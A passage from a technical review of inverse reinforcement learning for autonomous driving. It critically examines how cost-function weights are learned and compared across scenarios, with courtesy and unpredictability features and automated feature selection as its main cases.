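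Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in closed loop at a four-way intersection, using a simple two-dimensional driving simulator and computer-generated demonstrations. To test transfer to a new manoeuvre, they learned the limits from left and right turns and then rewarded the car for going straight. To test transfer to new traffic, they learned the limits among very defensive drivers and applied them among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL kept violations low in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations its policies also earned high rewards. Policies from maximum-entropy IRL earned reasonable rewards and usually avoided crashes, but they often broke speed limits or came too close to other vehicles. These violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. An idealised imitator did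 better than CoCoRL under the original conditions, but it failed at the new manoeuvre and drove unsafely among the aggressive drivers.

CoCoRL's safety record comes partly from a fallback in which the car stood still before the intersection and received no reward when the optimiser found no policy that met the learned limits. That counts as safe in the simulator, but a car that stops without warning on a real road may cause a collision behind it. Recordings of real drivers would also weaken the assumption that every demonstration is safe. If one of those drivers habitually tailgates, their average feature values become a corner of the set that CoCoRL accepts as safe, so it will allow equally short gaps.

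## Comparing cost functions across driving scenarios

If drivers trade off comfort, speed and risk in much the same way everywhere, cost functions fitted in different scenarios should have similar weights. Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared cost functions across three driving scenarios in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving*. They reviewed the cost functions in earlier work, set conditions that demonstrations must meet to be usable in IRL, and used IRL to explore features and learn weights in each scenario.

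*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, lists the weights for free driving and merging side by side. The weight on jerk differs between the two by a factor of about fifty. Drivers may care much less about smoothness when they merge, but several other explanations would produce the same difference.

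### Cost terms in earlier planners

Planners built for different kinds of driving have long used different cost terms. Naumann (2020) gives several examples in *Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles*. Stanley, the robot car that won a 2005 race on a course with no moving traffic, chose among paths shifted left or right of a given route. Its cost covered obstacles, the road border and the car's dynamic limits. A later planner by Ziegler and colleagues, designed for ordinary roads, penalised deviation from the lane centre and from a desired speed, but had to hand over to a standard adaptive cruise control to follow other cars or stop. Graf and colleagues removed the need for this handover by changing the cost to penalise jerk, acceleration and deviation from a trajectory computed with a car-following model.

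The change makes sense because a desired speed explains little about a driver stuck behind a lorry. Every sensible candidate trajectory is slower than the driver wants, and the driver is mainly choosing a gap. An algorithm with a speed feature but no gap feature can fit this behaviour only by lowering the weight on speed, even if the driver wants to go as fast as on an empty road.

### Conditions on the recordings

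Recordings seldom show a whole journey, and Naumann describes the joint paper as work on recovering cost functions from parts of human-driven trajectories. Partial trajectories can be misleading. For example, if a driver slows down for a queue just outside the camera's view, the driver appears in the recording to prefer low speeds.

One way around the problem is to compare the recorded trajectory only with candidates that reach the same final state at the same time. If the cost adds up over time, every part of a lowest-cost trajectory is also the lowest-cost way to get from that part's first state to its last, because otherwise replacing that part would lower the total cost. The queue affects the driver's final position and speed, but not the best way to reach them. This argument fails for features that do not add up over time, such as the smallest gap over the whole trajectory.

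Wu and colleagues define probabilities over trajectories with the same start and goal as the recorded one. Their features are averages over time steps, which are proportional to sums over time if all the candidates have the same duration. Huang and colleagues' five-second candidates, in contrast, end in different lanes and at different speeds, so the learned weights may also reflect what drivers expected to gain after those five seconds.

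Wu and colleagues also assume that each driver's cost function stays roughly the same throughout a recording, and their method ignores differences between drivers. They accept that the learned cost function is therefore an average over all the demonstrations.

### Free driving and merging at roundabouts

The recordings come from INTERACTION, a public dataset of traffic in several countries. For free driving, Wu and colleagues used 113 trajectories of cars crossing an American roundabout, 80 for training and 33 for testing. For merging, they used 233 pairs of cars at another American roundabout, with one car trying to enter and the other already inside. They trained on 150 pairs and tested on 83, using only the part of each recording where the two cars were interacting.

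Four features appear in both cost functions. The speed feature is the average squared difference from the speed limit, and the other three are the average squares of longitudinal acceleration, lateral acceleration and longitudinal jerk. The merging function has two more, both calculated over the next second assuming the cars keep their present speeds. "Future distance" is e raised to the negative of the smallest distance between the cars in that second. "Future interaction distance" uses the same formula, but with the difference between the two cars' distances to the point where their paths meet. Despite their names, both features increase as the gap shrinks.

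Future distance and future interaction distance measure different things. Suppose that two cars approach a merge point on roads at right angles, each 20 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. They are 28 metres apart now and will be 14 metres apart in a second, which is far enough apart that the future distance feature is practically zero. But the cars are equally far from the merge point and will arrive together, so the future interaction distance feature has its highest possible value, 1.

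To generate candidates, the sampler first searches for collision-free paths, treating each path as an elastic band that obstacles push away and lane centres attract. A simulated steering controller then smooths the paths so a car could follow them. For each path, the sampler computes the fastest speed profile within physical limits and adds variations around it. When another car is involved, it does this twice, once for yielding and once for going first.

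Because the sampler discards colliding paths, the learned weights do not need to reflect how bad a crash is. A planner that used the same weights with a sampler that kept some colliding paths could choose one of them.

The sampler can also distort the weights by producing more candidates of one kind than another. Suppose it generates 90 gentle candidates and 10 abrupt ones, all with the same cost. The maximum-entropy model then predicts a gentle choice 90 per cent of the time. If drivers in fact choose an abrupt trajectory half the time, the algorithm has to lower the cost of the abrupt ones by 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), even though the drivers may have no preference.

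Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. In an ablation, this step raised the likelihood of the human trajectories in both scenarios. It also cut the average position error in free driving from 0.26 to 0.21 metres, but the error in merging rose from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

The learned weights, scaled so that longitudinal acceleration always has a weight of 1, are:

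| Feature | Free driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Longitudinal jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Speed | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Future distance | not used | 0.007 |
| Future interaction distance | not used | 0.022 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that people care most about longitudinal acceleration in both scenarios. They write that during interaction, drivers pay more attention to future interaction distance and less to jerk and lateral acceleration. The order of the weights in the merging column fits this, but between the columns only the jerk weight falls sharply, and the tiny weight on lateral acceleration doubles.

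The merging column is implausible if read literally, since it would mean that drivers mind acceleration about 45 times as much as arriving at the merge point together with another car. The interaction feature can explain little in most scenes because the sampler has already removed the collisions and the exponential makes the feature nearly zero except in very close encounters.

### Predicting merges at other sites

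Wu and colleagues compared their method with three others. One is the single-trajectory method of Kuderer and colleagues. Another, by Levine and Koltun, approximates the reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function. Both use the same hand-made features as Wu and colleagues. The third method, guided cost learning, uses neural networks to learn features from the trajectories.

All four methods were trained on data from the roundabouts, then used without retraining to predict driving at other merging sites with different road layouts. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and recorded trajectories.

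| Method | Free driving, same site | Free driving, new sites | Merging, same site | Merging, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Kuderer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Levine and Koltun | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

This is an open-loop test of transfer to a new place with much the same manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues did not test the free-driving weights on merging or the merging weights on free driving, so the results do not show whether either set transfers to a new manoeuvre.

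The merging weights transferred well to the new sites, where the error was only 0.006 metres higher than on the original test set. That difference is too small to interpret, because two reported errors for the same method on the original test set differ by the same amount. The main results list 0.066 metres and the ablation lists 0.072, although the likelihoods agree. In free driving, the error rose to three and a half times its original value. One possible reason is the speed feature, which is based on the assumption that drivers want to travel at the speed limit. If people drive well below the limit at one site and close to it at another, the same weights cannot fit both.

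The neural network's error of almost 47 metres is weaker evidence for hand-made features than its size suggests. The network also did badly at the original site, with an error of 3.73 metres in free driving, and Wu and colleagues suggest that their training sets were too small for it. It also differed from the other methods in more than its features, because it learned its own policy to generate trajectories instead of using a sampler built on knowledge of driving. The comparison shows that, with 80 demonstrations, a small model with a good sampler did better than a network trained from scratch. To isolate the effect of meaningful features, researchers would have to give the network the same candidate trajectories and enough data to fit the original site well.

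Wu and colleagues also report the likelihood of the human trajectories, and their method comes first in every test. But they calculate this likelihood over candidates from their own sampler, and their method maximises nearly the same quantity in training, so the position error is the fairer comparison.

### Scaling by the largest value in the dataset

Like Huang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues first divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset to make the weights comparable. The weight on the unscaled feature is w/M, where w is the learned weight and M is the feature's largest value, so a table of learned weights is incomplete without the maxima.

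The effect can be large for the distance features because they decay exponentially with distance. Suppose each pair of cars keeps a constant distance, and the closest pair is 2 metres apart at one site and 4 metres apart at another. The largest values of the feature are then e⁻² and e⁻⁴. For two cars 6 metres apart, the scaled feature is e⁻⁴, or 0.018, at the first site and e⁻², or 0.135, at the second. The same weight therefore penalises the same gap more than seven times as heavily at the second site, only because no cars there came closer than 4 metres.

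An engineer can avoid this by treating the training maxima as part of the cost function and reusing them at the new site. Wu and colleagues do not say which maxima they used at the new merging sites. If they recalculated the maxima there, their test changed the effective weights as well as the location.

A maximum is also sensitive to a single bad recording, especially for jerk. The recordings give a position every 0.1 seconds, and the jerk feature divides the change in acceleration by that interval, so an error of 0.1 m/s² in one acceleration value shifts the jerk on either side of it by 1 m/s³. One noisy trajectory can set the maximum for the whole dataset and make the jerk of all the others look very small.

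### Why the weights might differ

Drivers may really have different priorities when they merge. A sudden change in acceleration is unpleasant, but missing a gap may be worse. Engineers make the same judgement when they set parameters by hand. For an experiment with lane changes in dense traffic, Naumann shortened the desired time gap in his car-following model from 2 to 0.7 seconds and raised its maximum acceleration from 1 to 1.4 m/s², because such lane changes require more dynamic driving.

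Scaling could account for some of the differences in the table. The speed weights, 0.14 and 0.102, would reflect the same unscaled trade-off with acceleration if the ratio between the two features' maxima were 37 per cent higher in the free-driving data, which is easily possible. Explaining the jerk weights the same way would require the ratio of the jerk feature's maximum to the acceleration feature's maximum to be about fifty times higher in free driving. Both features are squares, so the ratio for the underlying quantities would have to be about seven times higher. Scaling alone is unlikely to explain the difference in jerk weights, though a noisy maximum could contribute.

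The jerk weight may also be poorly determined. If candidates differ only in how hard they brake, with the same duration and speed-curve shape, then doubling the braking doubles the jerk, and both squared features quadruple. The recordings then determine only the combined effect of the two weights. Wu and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the weights, so the algorithm uses whichever feature achieves that effect with the smaller weight. All the weight goes to acceleration if the scaled jerk feature is 5 per cent smaller than the acceleration feature for every candidate, and to jerk if it is 5 per cent larger. Real candidates vary in shape and duration, which makes this switch less abrupt, but a small difference between two datasets can still move a lot of weight from one feature to the other.

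Measurement noise also lowers the jerk weight. The sampler generates smooth polynomial speed curves, while recorded trajectories contain tracking errors, so the human appears to have chosen more jerk than most of the sampled alternatives contain. The algorithm then infers that people hardly mind jerk. The prediction errors fit this explanation. For all three methods with hand-made features, the relative error in jerk is much higher in merging than in free driving (0.54 against 0.20 for the method of Wu and colleagues). But the same pattern would appear if merging drivers brake abruptly for reasons that the features do not capture.

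A missing feature is harder to rule out because the two cost functions use different sets of features. The merging function includes two features for the other car, and adding a feature can change all the other weights. Neither function has a feature for right of way, or for a third car behind the one in the roundabout. Sudden braking for that third car would distort the weights on jerk and acceleration, much as the unmeasured slip road distorted the weight on gap risk.

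The mix of drivers may also differ. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, criticise the usual assumption that a single cost function applies to a whole dataset. The two roundabouts have different drivers, so if more hurried commuters use one of them, its average weights will differ even if no driver changes priorities between scenarios.

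### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing fitted weights across two or three scenarios cannot distinguish between these explanations. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for their weights and do not refit them at the new merging sites, so their results do not show how much the weights would vary between two samples of the same kind of driving.

Resampling the demonstrations and refitting would show how stable the weights are. Each fit takes five or six minutes, so a hundred refits would take at most ten hours. If the jerk weight ranged from 0.007 to 0.363 among resampled sets of free-driving trajectories, that variation would be enough to explain the difference from merging. Stable weights would be less conclusive, because the penalty on large weights can produce the same arbitrary values in every fit.

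Exchanging the weights is a more informative test. A researcher would convert both functions to common units, use the same four features in each, and use the merging weights to predict free driving. If they predicted it as well as the weights learned from free driving, the difference between the two sets would not matter in practice for free driving. If they did clearly worse, scaling and undetermined weights could not fully explain the difference, and the researcher would still have to distinguish between different priorities, different drivers, noise and a missing feature. Recording the same people in both scenarios would remove the differences between drivers. Adding a suspected missing feature and refitting would show whether the weights move closer together.

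The result of a comparison also depends on how researchers divide driving into scenarios. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, recommend evaluating comparable scenarios together, because people's behaviour varies between scenarios. They would group recordings by manoeuvre, such as all lane changes or all unprotected left turns. Grouping by a low-level property, such as the speed a car reaches, would remove some of the variety the model has to handle. Finer categories make it more likely that one set of weights fits everything in a category, but they leave fewer demonstrations for each. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) also points out that learning a separate function for every situation works only for situations identified in advance.

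## Testing one added feature: courtesy and unpredictability

To test whether a cost function is missing a feature, researchers can learn the function twice from the same recordings, with and without the feature, and see which version comes closer to human driving in recordings held back from training. Adding a feature never worsens the best fit to the training data, even if the feature is meaningless, because the algorithm can set its weight to zero. On held-out recordings, a meaningless feature can make the fit worse.

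Two research groups have applied this kind of ablation to motorway lane changes. One added a feature for the trouble a driver causes others, and the other added features for how unpredictably nearby cars behave.

### Courtesy as a cost to someone else

A planner that can predict human reactions knows that a driver will brake if it cuts in, so it has a reason to cut in. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, respond to this problem by adding the other driver's inconvenience to the car's cost:

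C = C_self + λ × C_courtesy

C_courtesy = max(0, C_other − C_alt)

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort. C_other is the other driver's cost, given what the car does and how that driver responds. C_alt is the lowest cost the other driver could have had in an alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy.

Suppose the other driver's cost is 2 in the alternative, 5 if the car merges close in front, and 2.5 if it leaves a wide gap. The courtesy costs are then 3 and 0.5. If the car's own costs are 1 for the close merge and 2 for the wide one, it chooses the wide one whenever λ is above 0.4.

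Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the car is absent, it does everything it can to help the other driver, or it carries on as before. They argue that penalising the other driver's whole cost would make the car too cautious. But C_alt is the same for every candidate trajectory in a scene, so subtracting it does not by itself change the car's choice. It affects the choice only through the max, which gives the car no credit for leaving the other driver better off than in the alternative. The other driver cannot be better off than in the second alternative, so under that alternative the courtesy term ranks the candidates exactly as the other driver's whole cost would.

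In a simulated lane change, all three alternatives gave the same baseline, because the other driver would have kept a steady speed in each. They gave different results when a human driver wanted to turn right in front of an autonomous car coming from the left. If the alternative was that the autonomous car carried on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the "courteous" car went first. With either of the other alternatives, it slowed down and let the human go. Lane-change recordings can therefore support the courtesy term without showing which version of it a car should use at a junction.

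### Lane changes on Interstate 80

To test whether human drivers are courteous in this sense, Sun and colleagues used 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. The recordings came from NGSIM, a public collection of traffic data that also supplied Huang and colleagues' Highway 101 data. Sun and colleagues trained two cost functions on 100 of the lane changes and tested them on the other 53. Both had features for speed, jerk, steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to surrounding cars, but only one had the courtesy term.

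On the test set, trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues call the improvement in fit significant, but they show it only in a chart, without stating the change in error or reporting a significance test, so its size and reliability are unclear even though its direction is clear. The test also covers only mild transfer, to new recordings of the same manoeuvre on the same road.

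The learned weights, scaled so that distance to the target lane always has a weight of 1, changed dramatically:

| Feature | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not used | 98,900 |

The weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100 while the weight on jerk rose by a similar factor, so the ratio between them changed by a factor of roughly 12,000. A reader might conclude from the first column that these drivers care mainly about speed and from the second that they care mainly about smoothness, although both columns describe the same 100 lane changes. Without margins of error, we cannot tell whether the missing courtesy term distorted the first set of weights or the recordings hardly determine the balance between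 speed and jerk.

Huang and colleagues provide some independent support from Highway 101. They included a feature for the braking that a candidate trajectory would cause in other cars, and describe it as critical to evaluating candidates. This feature is simpler than the courtesy term because it does not require a complete cost function for the other driver.

### Measuring unpredictability by forecasting errors

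*Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) starts from the idea that drivers keep their distance from a car that behaves erratically. It measures a car's unpredictability, z, as the average distance between the car's actual positions over the last 0.2 seconds and the positions an existing neural network had forecast for it.

Their baseline function has five features: distance to the target lane, difference from the average speed of nearby traffic, turning rate, and two features for the time gap to cars ahead and behind. The second function adds two more, which are the time-gap features with the squared distance d² replaced by d² − cz², where c is a constant. If a car is 20 metres away and cz² is 144, the new feature has the same value as the original would for a car 16 metres away, since 400 − 144 = 16².

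Under the formula, a car can respond to an unpredictable neighbour only by treating it as closer than it is. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) offers an alternative, a "confidence" reward for situations in which one response by the other driver is much more likely than any other. In simulations of a roundabout, a car that pursued only this reward blocked or chased the other car, which left that car fewer options. The average distance between the two was 5.74 metres, compared with 8.74 for a selfish car and 10.26 for a courteous one. A preference for predictable neighbours can therefore bring a car closer to them or keep it further away, depending on how the designers define the feature.

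### Gains on three sets of recordings

Samavi and colleagues used lane changes from the two NGSIM motorways and from highD, a set of German motorway recordings. They kept the forecasting network developers' split between training and test data, because the network might otherwise have already seen some of the test cars, making them look more predictable than they were. The table combines the three traffic periods on each NGSIM motorway, weighted by the number of lane changes.

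| Recordings | Training | Test | Test error without the new features | Test error with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 80 | 520 | 90 | 3.88 m | 3.80 m |
| Highway 101 | 342 | 65 | 5.11 m | 4.52 m |
| highD | 55 | 8 | 4.39 m | 4.13 m |

The improvement is about 12 per cent on Highway 101 and 2 per cent on Interstate 80, and Samavi and colleagues give a weighted average of 5.86 per cent. They attribute the variation to unpredictable situations, which were rare in all the recordings and unevenly distributed among them. As in the courtesy study, the test measures transfer to new recordings from the same roads.

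The paper does not report a significance test. The baseline's errors vary widely between trajectories, with standard deviations from 1.6 to 4.9 metres, but this is not enough to tell whether the improvement is reliable. Because both functions planned the same lane changes, that depends on how much the difference between their errors varies from one lane change to the next, which the paper does not give. The error fell in all seven test sets (three periods on each American road, plus highD). If the sets were independent and the new features were equally likely to help or harm, the chance of seven improvements would be 1 in 128. This is some evidence against pure luck, but it does not show that unpredictability caused the improvement.

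The test also gives the planner information that a driver would not have. The planner optimises the whole lane change at once, using the recorded positions and unpredictability of the surrounding cars at every future moment. A car on the road could measure only how unpredictable the cars around it have been so far, and would have to plan as if they will continue in the same way.

An earlier version of the study, Samavi's *Accounting for Unpredictability in Autonomous Driving Behaviour* (2021), had less favourable results. It used a different formula, in which the desired gap grows with unpredictability. On the combined Interstate 80 data, the algorithm set the new weight to zero, so there was no improvement. On Highway 101, the test error fell by 9.57 per cent, but the test set had only nine lane changes.

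Samavi also fitted separate weights to 24 subsets of the training data, divided by road, traffic period and starting lane. The new weight was zero in half of them. His average improvement of 6.83 per cent excludes these twelve subsets, and counting them as zero would bring it below 4 per cent. The error increased in two of the other twelve, even though it was measured on the training data. This can happen because the algorithm maximises the likelihood of the human trajectories, which does not guarantee that the lowest-cost trajectory will be closer to the human one.

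### Whether the weight holds elsewhere

The weight on unpredictability also varied widely between Samavi's subsets. In the busiest period on Highway 101, it was 6 for lane changes starting in lane 2, 24 in lane 3, 68 in lane 4 and 338 in lane 5. Each subset has only 14 to 45 lane changes, and Samavi rescaled the features separately in each one, so some of this variation may be artificial. Even so, the weight varied by a factor of more than 50 between lanes of the same road in the same quarter of an hour, which makes it hard to argue that it will transfer to a roundabout in another country.

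Researchers who have used courtesy in other scenarios do not expect its weight to be constant either. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes almost the same courtesy feature in a model of merging, but uses different sets of features for different scenarios and decisions. It suggests that drivers with right of way probably care less about courtesy than those without.

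Wang and colleagues studied 219 pairs of cars at two American roundabouts and one German one, and estimated each driver's weights from the driver's recent movements. They found considerable courtesy even towards drivers without right of way, and report that preferences differ significantly between cultures. However, only 26 of the pairs came from the German roundabout, and with only one German site, the study cannot separate the effect of country from that of road layout. They also define courtesy differently, as how little the car changes the probabilities of the other driver's actions, so its weight is not comparable with λ.

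A high courtesy weight can also produce behaviour that would not appear in a lane change. In one simulation by Sun and colleagues, a car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. With a high enough weight, it first reversed to block a third car so that the oncoming human could pass undisturbed. They concede that this may not be practical on real roads. They also doubt that a weight learned from human drivers is necessarily right for an autonomous car, since designers might want the car to be more courteous than people are.

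### When an added feature stands in for another

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when ordinary IRL ignores missing information, it still fits a reward that makes the recorded actions appear optimal. A new feature can therefore improve the fit merely because it correlates with the real reason for those actions, much as the weight on gap risk absorbed the effect of merging traffic in the slip-road example.

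The courtesy term could improve the predictions even if every driver in the recordings were entirely selfish and, when changing lanes, cared only about being hit from behind. The selfish cost function of Sun and colleagues measures only the distance to other cars, so a car approaching fast from behind counts the same as one falling back at the same distance. The courtesy term also reflects that car's speed, because it depends on how the driver behind would have to respond.

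Unpredictability could similarly be a proxy for speed differences. The baseline of Samavi and colleagues divides the distance to the car ahead by the planner's own speed and ignores the other car's speed. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, the forecast is wrong and the gap also shrinks quickly, so a driver who reacts only to the shrinking gap will seem to dislike unpredictability.

In one of the paper's examples, a car ahead unexpectedly sped up, so it was unpredictable but moving away. The planner with the new features continued to stay back, but the human driver did not. A single lane change is weak evidence, but here the driver's behaviour fits a concern with the gap better than a concern with unpredictability.

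The 0.2-second window may also be too short. A person who has decided that a driver is erratic will probably stay wary for some time, but this measure returns to normal almost as soon as the car does. Recording errors also matter over such a short window, because a car that unexpectedly brakes at 3 m/s² will be only 6 centimetres behind where it would have been at constant speed.

Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that any extra feature might have improved the fit if it differed enough from the existing ones. Researchers could check this by swapping each lane change's unpredictability values with those of another, refitting the weights and repeating this many times. If the shuffled values reduced the test error as much as the real ones did, the improvement would come from the added flexibility alone.

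Shuffling would not show whether courtesy is standing in for a missing feature, because it also destroys the correlation between the two. To test this, researchers need to add the suspected missing feature, such as closing speed, to both versions of the cost function and repeat the comparison. If courtesy still reduces the error on held-out recordings, it contains information that closing speed does not. If the improvement disappears, courtesy may have been a stand-in, or the two features may be too closely correlated in these recordings to separate.

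The most informative scenes are ones where the two explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a driver at 25 metres per second might have the chance to pull out 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35. The car behind could slow to the same speed by braking gently, at 1 m/s², and still be 30 metres away. The danger is small, but the driver behind would lose nearly a third of their speed. A driver who worries only about a collision will pull out, while a courteous one may wait. To test unpredictability, a driving simulator could show people two cars at the same distance and speed, one of which had been weaving ten seconds earlier. Drivers who left more room for that car would be responding to its past behaviour, which neither closing speed nor the 0.2-second measure can explain.

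## Choosing or learning features automatically

An ablation can only test a feature that a researcher has thought of, such as courtesy. Other methods search a large set of candidate features, or let users and language models supply new ones. Most experiments with these methods use simulated robots or a robot arm, and only a few involve driving.

### Polynomials as candidate features

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) build features from a system's state, the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. Their candidates are every state variable, its square, and the product of every pair of variables. A state with d variables gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 14 for four variables and 230 for twenty.

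They justify this choice with a short proof. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's average features, so a learner with speed v and v² as features matches the averages of both. The variance of speed is the average of v² minus the square of the average of v, so the learner matches that too. For example, if a driver's speed averages 20 metres per second and its square averages 404, the variance is 4 for both driver and learner. If products of two variables are also features, the learner matches covariances, such as how strongly speed and following distance rise together.

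Matching these statistics makes the learner resemble the demonstrator in the same conditions, but the learned cost may not work elsewhere. Suppose drivers on a motorway aim for 30 metres per second. The cost (v − 30)² equals v² − 60v + 900, so the algorithm can represent it using a weight of 1 on v² and −60 on v. (The 900 cancels between candidate trajectories of the same duration.) In a town, this cost would still be lowest at 30 metres per second, whereas a hand-made feature for the difference from the speed limit would adjust. Polynomials can express that feature too if the limit u is a state variable, because (v − u)² = v² − 2uv + u². But if every recording comes from a road with the same limit, uv is proportional to v, and the recordings fit both versions equally well.

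Using all the candidates would let the algorithm fit noise, so Baimukashev and colleagues keep only some of them. Under the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant. A feature that belongs in the reward should therefore tend to correlate with the log-probability. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations, using kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded state and averages the curves.
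2. Multiply the probabilities of the states in each trajectory to get a probability for the whole trajectory.
3. Add up each candidate feature along each trajectory, and calculate an F-statistic, which measures how strongly these totals correlate with the log-probabilities.
4. Keep the features with the highest F-statistics and learn their weights by maximum-entropy IRL, training a policy by reinforcement learning each time the weights change.

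The third step examines each feature separately, so it can keep two features that carry the same information or discard one that is useful only in combination with another, such as uv, which is useful only with v². The weight-learning step can reduce the weight of a duplicate, but it cannot restore a discarded feature.

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems, none of which involves driving. The goal is to swing a pendulum upright in Pendulum, balance a pole on a moving cart in CartPole, and swing a two-part arm above a certain height in Acrobot. The 100 or 200 demonstrations for each task came from policies trained on the true reward. The table shows the average true reward the learned policies earned in ten simulations from varied starting conditions (higher is better).

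| Task | State variables only | All candidates | Hand-picked features | Selected features | Benchmark with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −221 | −214 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 115 | 93 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −132 | −500 | −135 | −74 |

Feature selection made a large difference only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, it did about as well as using every candidate feature. Each step in Acrobot subtracts one point, so the scores imply that the learned policy took almost twice as long as the benchmark. Baimukashev and colleagues report that selection used significantly fewer features than the full set, but do not say how many.

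### A reward with 10 to 20 terms

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to four simulated walking and running robots. It adds products of three variables, which gives 1,139 candidate features for a robot with 17 state variables. It also estimates the probability of each state given the previous one. The first method treated states as independent, so it would have assigned a high probability to a trajectory that jumped back and forth between common states.

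They call the selection unsupervised because it never uses the true reward. To reduce overfitting, they add trajectories from a barely trained policy and label them as improbable. These poor trajectories may also help identify features that good demonstrations cannot. A quantity that every expert keeps constant cannot correlate with anything among the experts' trajectories, but it may differ clearly in the poor ones.

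The next table compares the results with hand-picked features and with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, which here uses a 609-parameter neural network as its reward.

| Robot | Terms kept | Selected features | Hand-picked features | Adversarial IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
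| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The selected features did best on all four robots, though the lead on HalfCheetah is small. On Ant they scored above the expert, but both scores have standard deviations of nearly 1,000. The adversarial baseline may be weaker than it could be. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 4,308 on Ant for the same adversarial method with 200 demonstrations. The scores are not directly comparable because the set-up differs (a policy trained on the true reward scored 6,239 there), but the method can clearly do better than a negative score.

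Baimukashev and colleagues note that a reward based only on the state should be robust to changes in dynamics, as Fu and colleagues argued. The tests by Baimukashev's group change only the starting conditions, which is the mildest kind of transfer. The group has not yet tried real robots or human demonstrations.

### Reading a product of two variables

The learned reward for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, is short enough to print:

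R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

Each variable is scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Half of the 12 terms contain s₈, the forward speed, which is consistent with the true reward for moving forward. Doubling the coefficient of s₈ raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. An engineer can therefore edit this reward and get roughly the expected result.

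Baimukashev and colleagues interpret the minus signs in front of s₂ and s₁₆ as penalties on joint movement, similar to the true reward's penalty on effort. But s₂ appears only in products with s₆. If s₀ is at its average, raising s₂ lowers the reward when s₆ is above average and increases it when s₆ is below average. The reward per unit of forward speed also varies. It is 1.59 when the other variables are average and falls to 0.45 when s₁₁ is two units below average. At three units below, it is slightly negative, so the formula rewards the robot for moving more slowly.

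Some products of variables would be easy to interpret in a driving cost. For example, a method that allows products of three factors could find lateral acceleration, which is speed squared times curvature. Speed times distance from the lane centre is less familiar, but a person could read it as a stronger penalty for leaving the centre at high speed. The cost becomes harder to interpret when the same variable appears in several terms, because no single weight then shows how much that variable matters. Polynomials also cannot exactly represent some familiar quantities, such as time headway, which is a distance divided by a speed.

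### Learning a feature from drivers' choices

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, ask drivers to choose between two simulated trajectories. They model the probability that a driver prefers A to B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the trajectories' total rewards. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two candidates, and a difference in reward of 1 makes the choice of A 73 per cent likely.

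The reward starts with four hand-coded features for lane position, speed, heading and closeness to another car. Katz and colleagues add a fifth, which a small neural network computes from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. They train the network and the reward weights together to predict the driver's answers.

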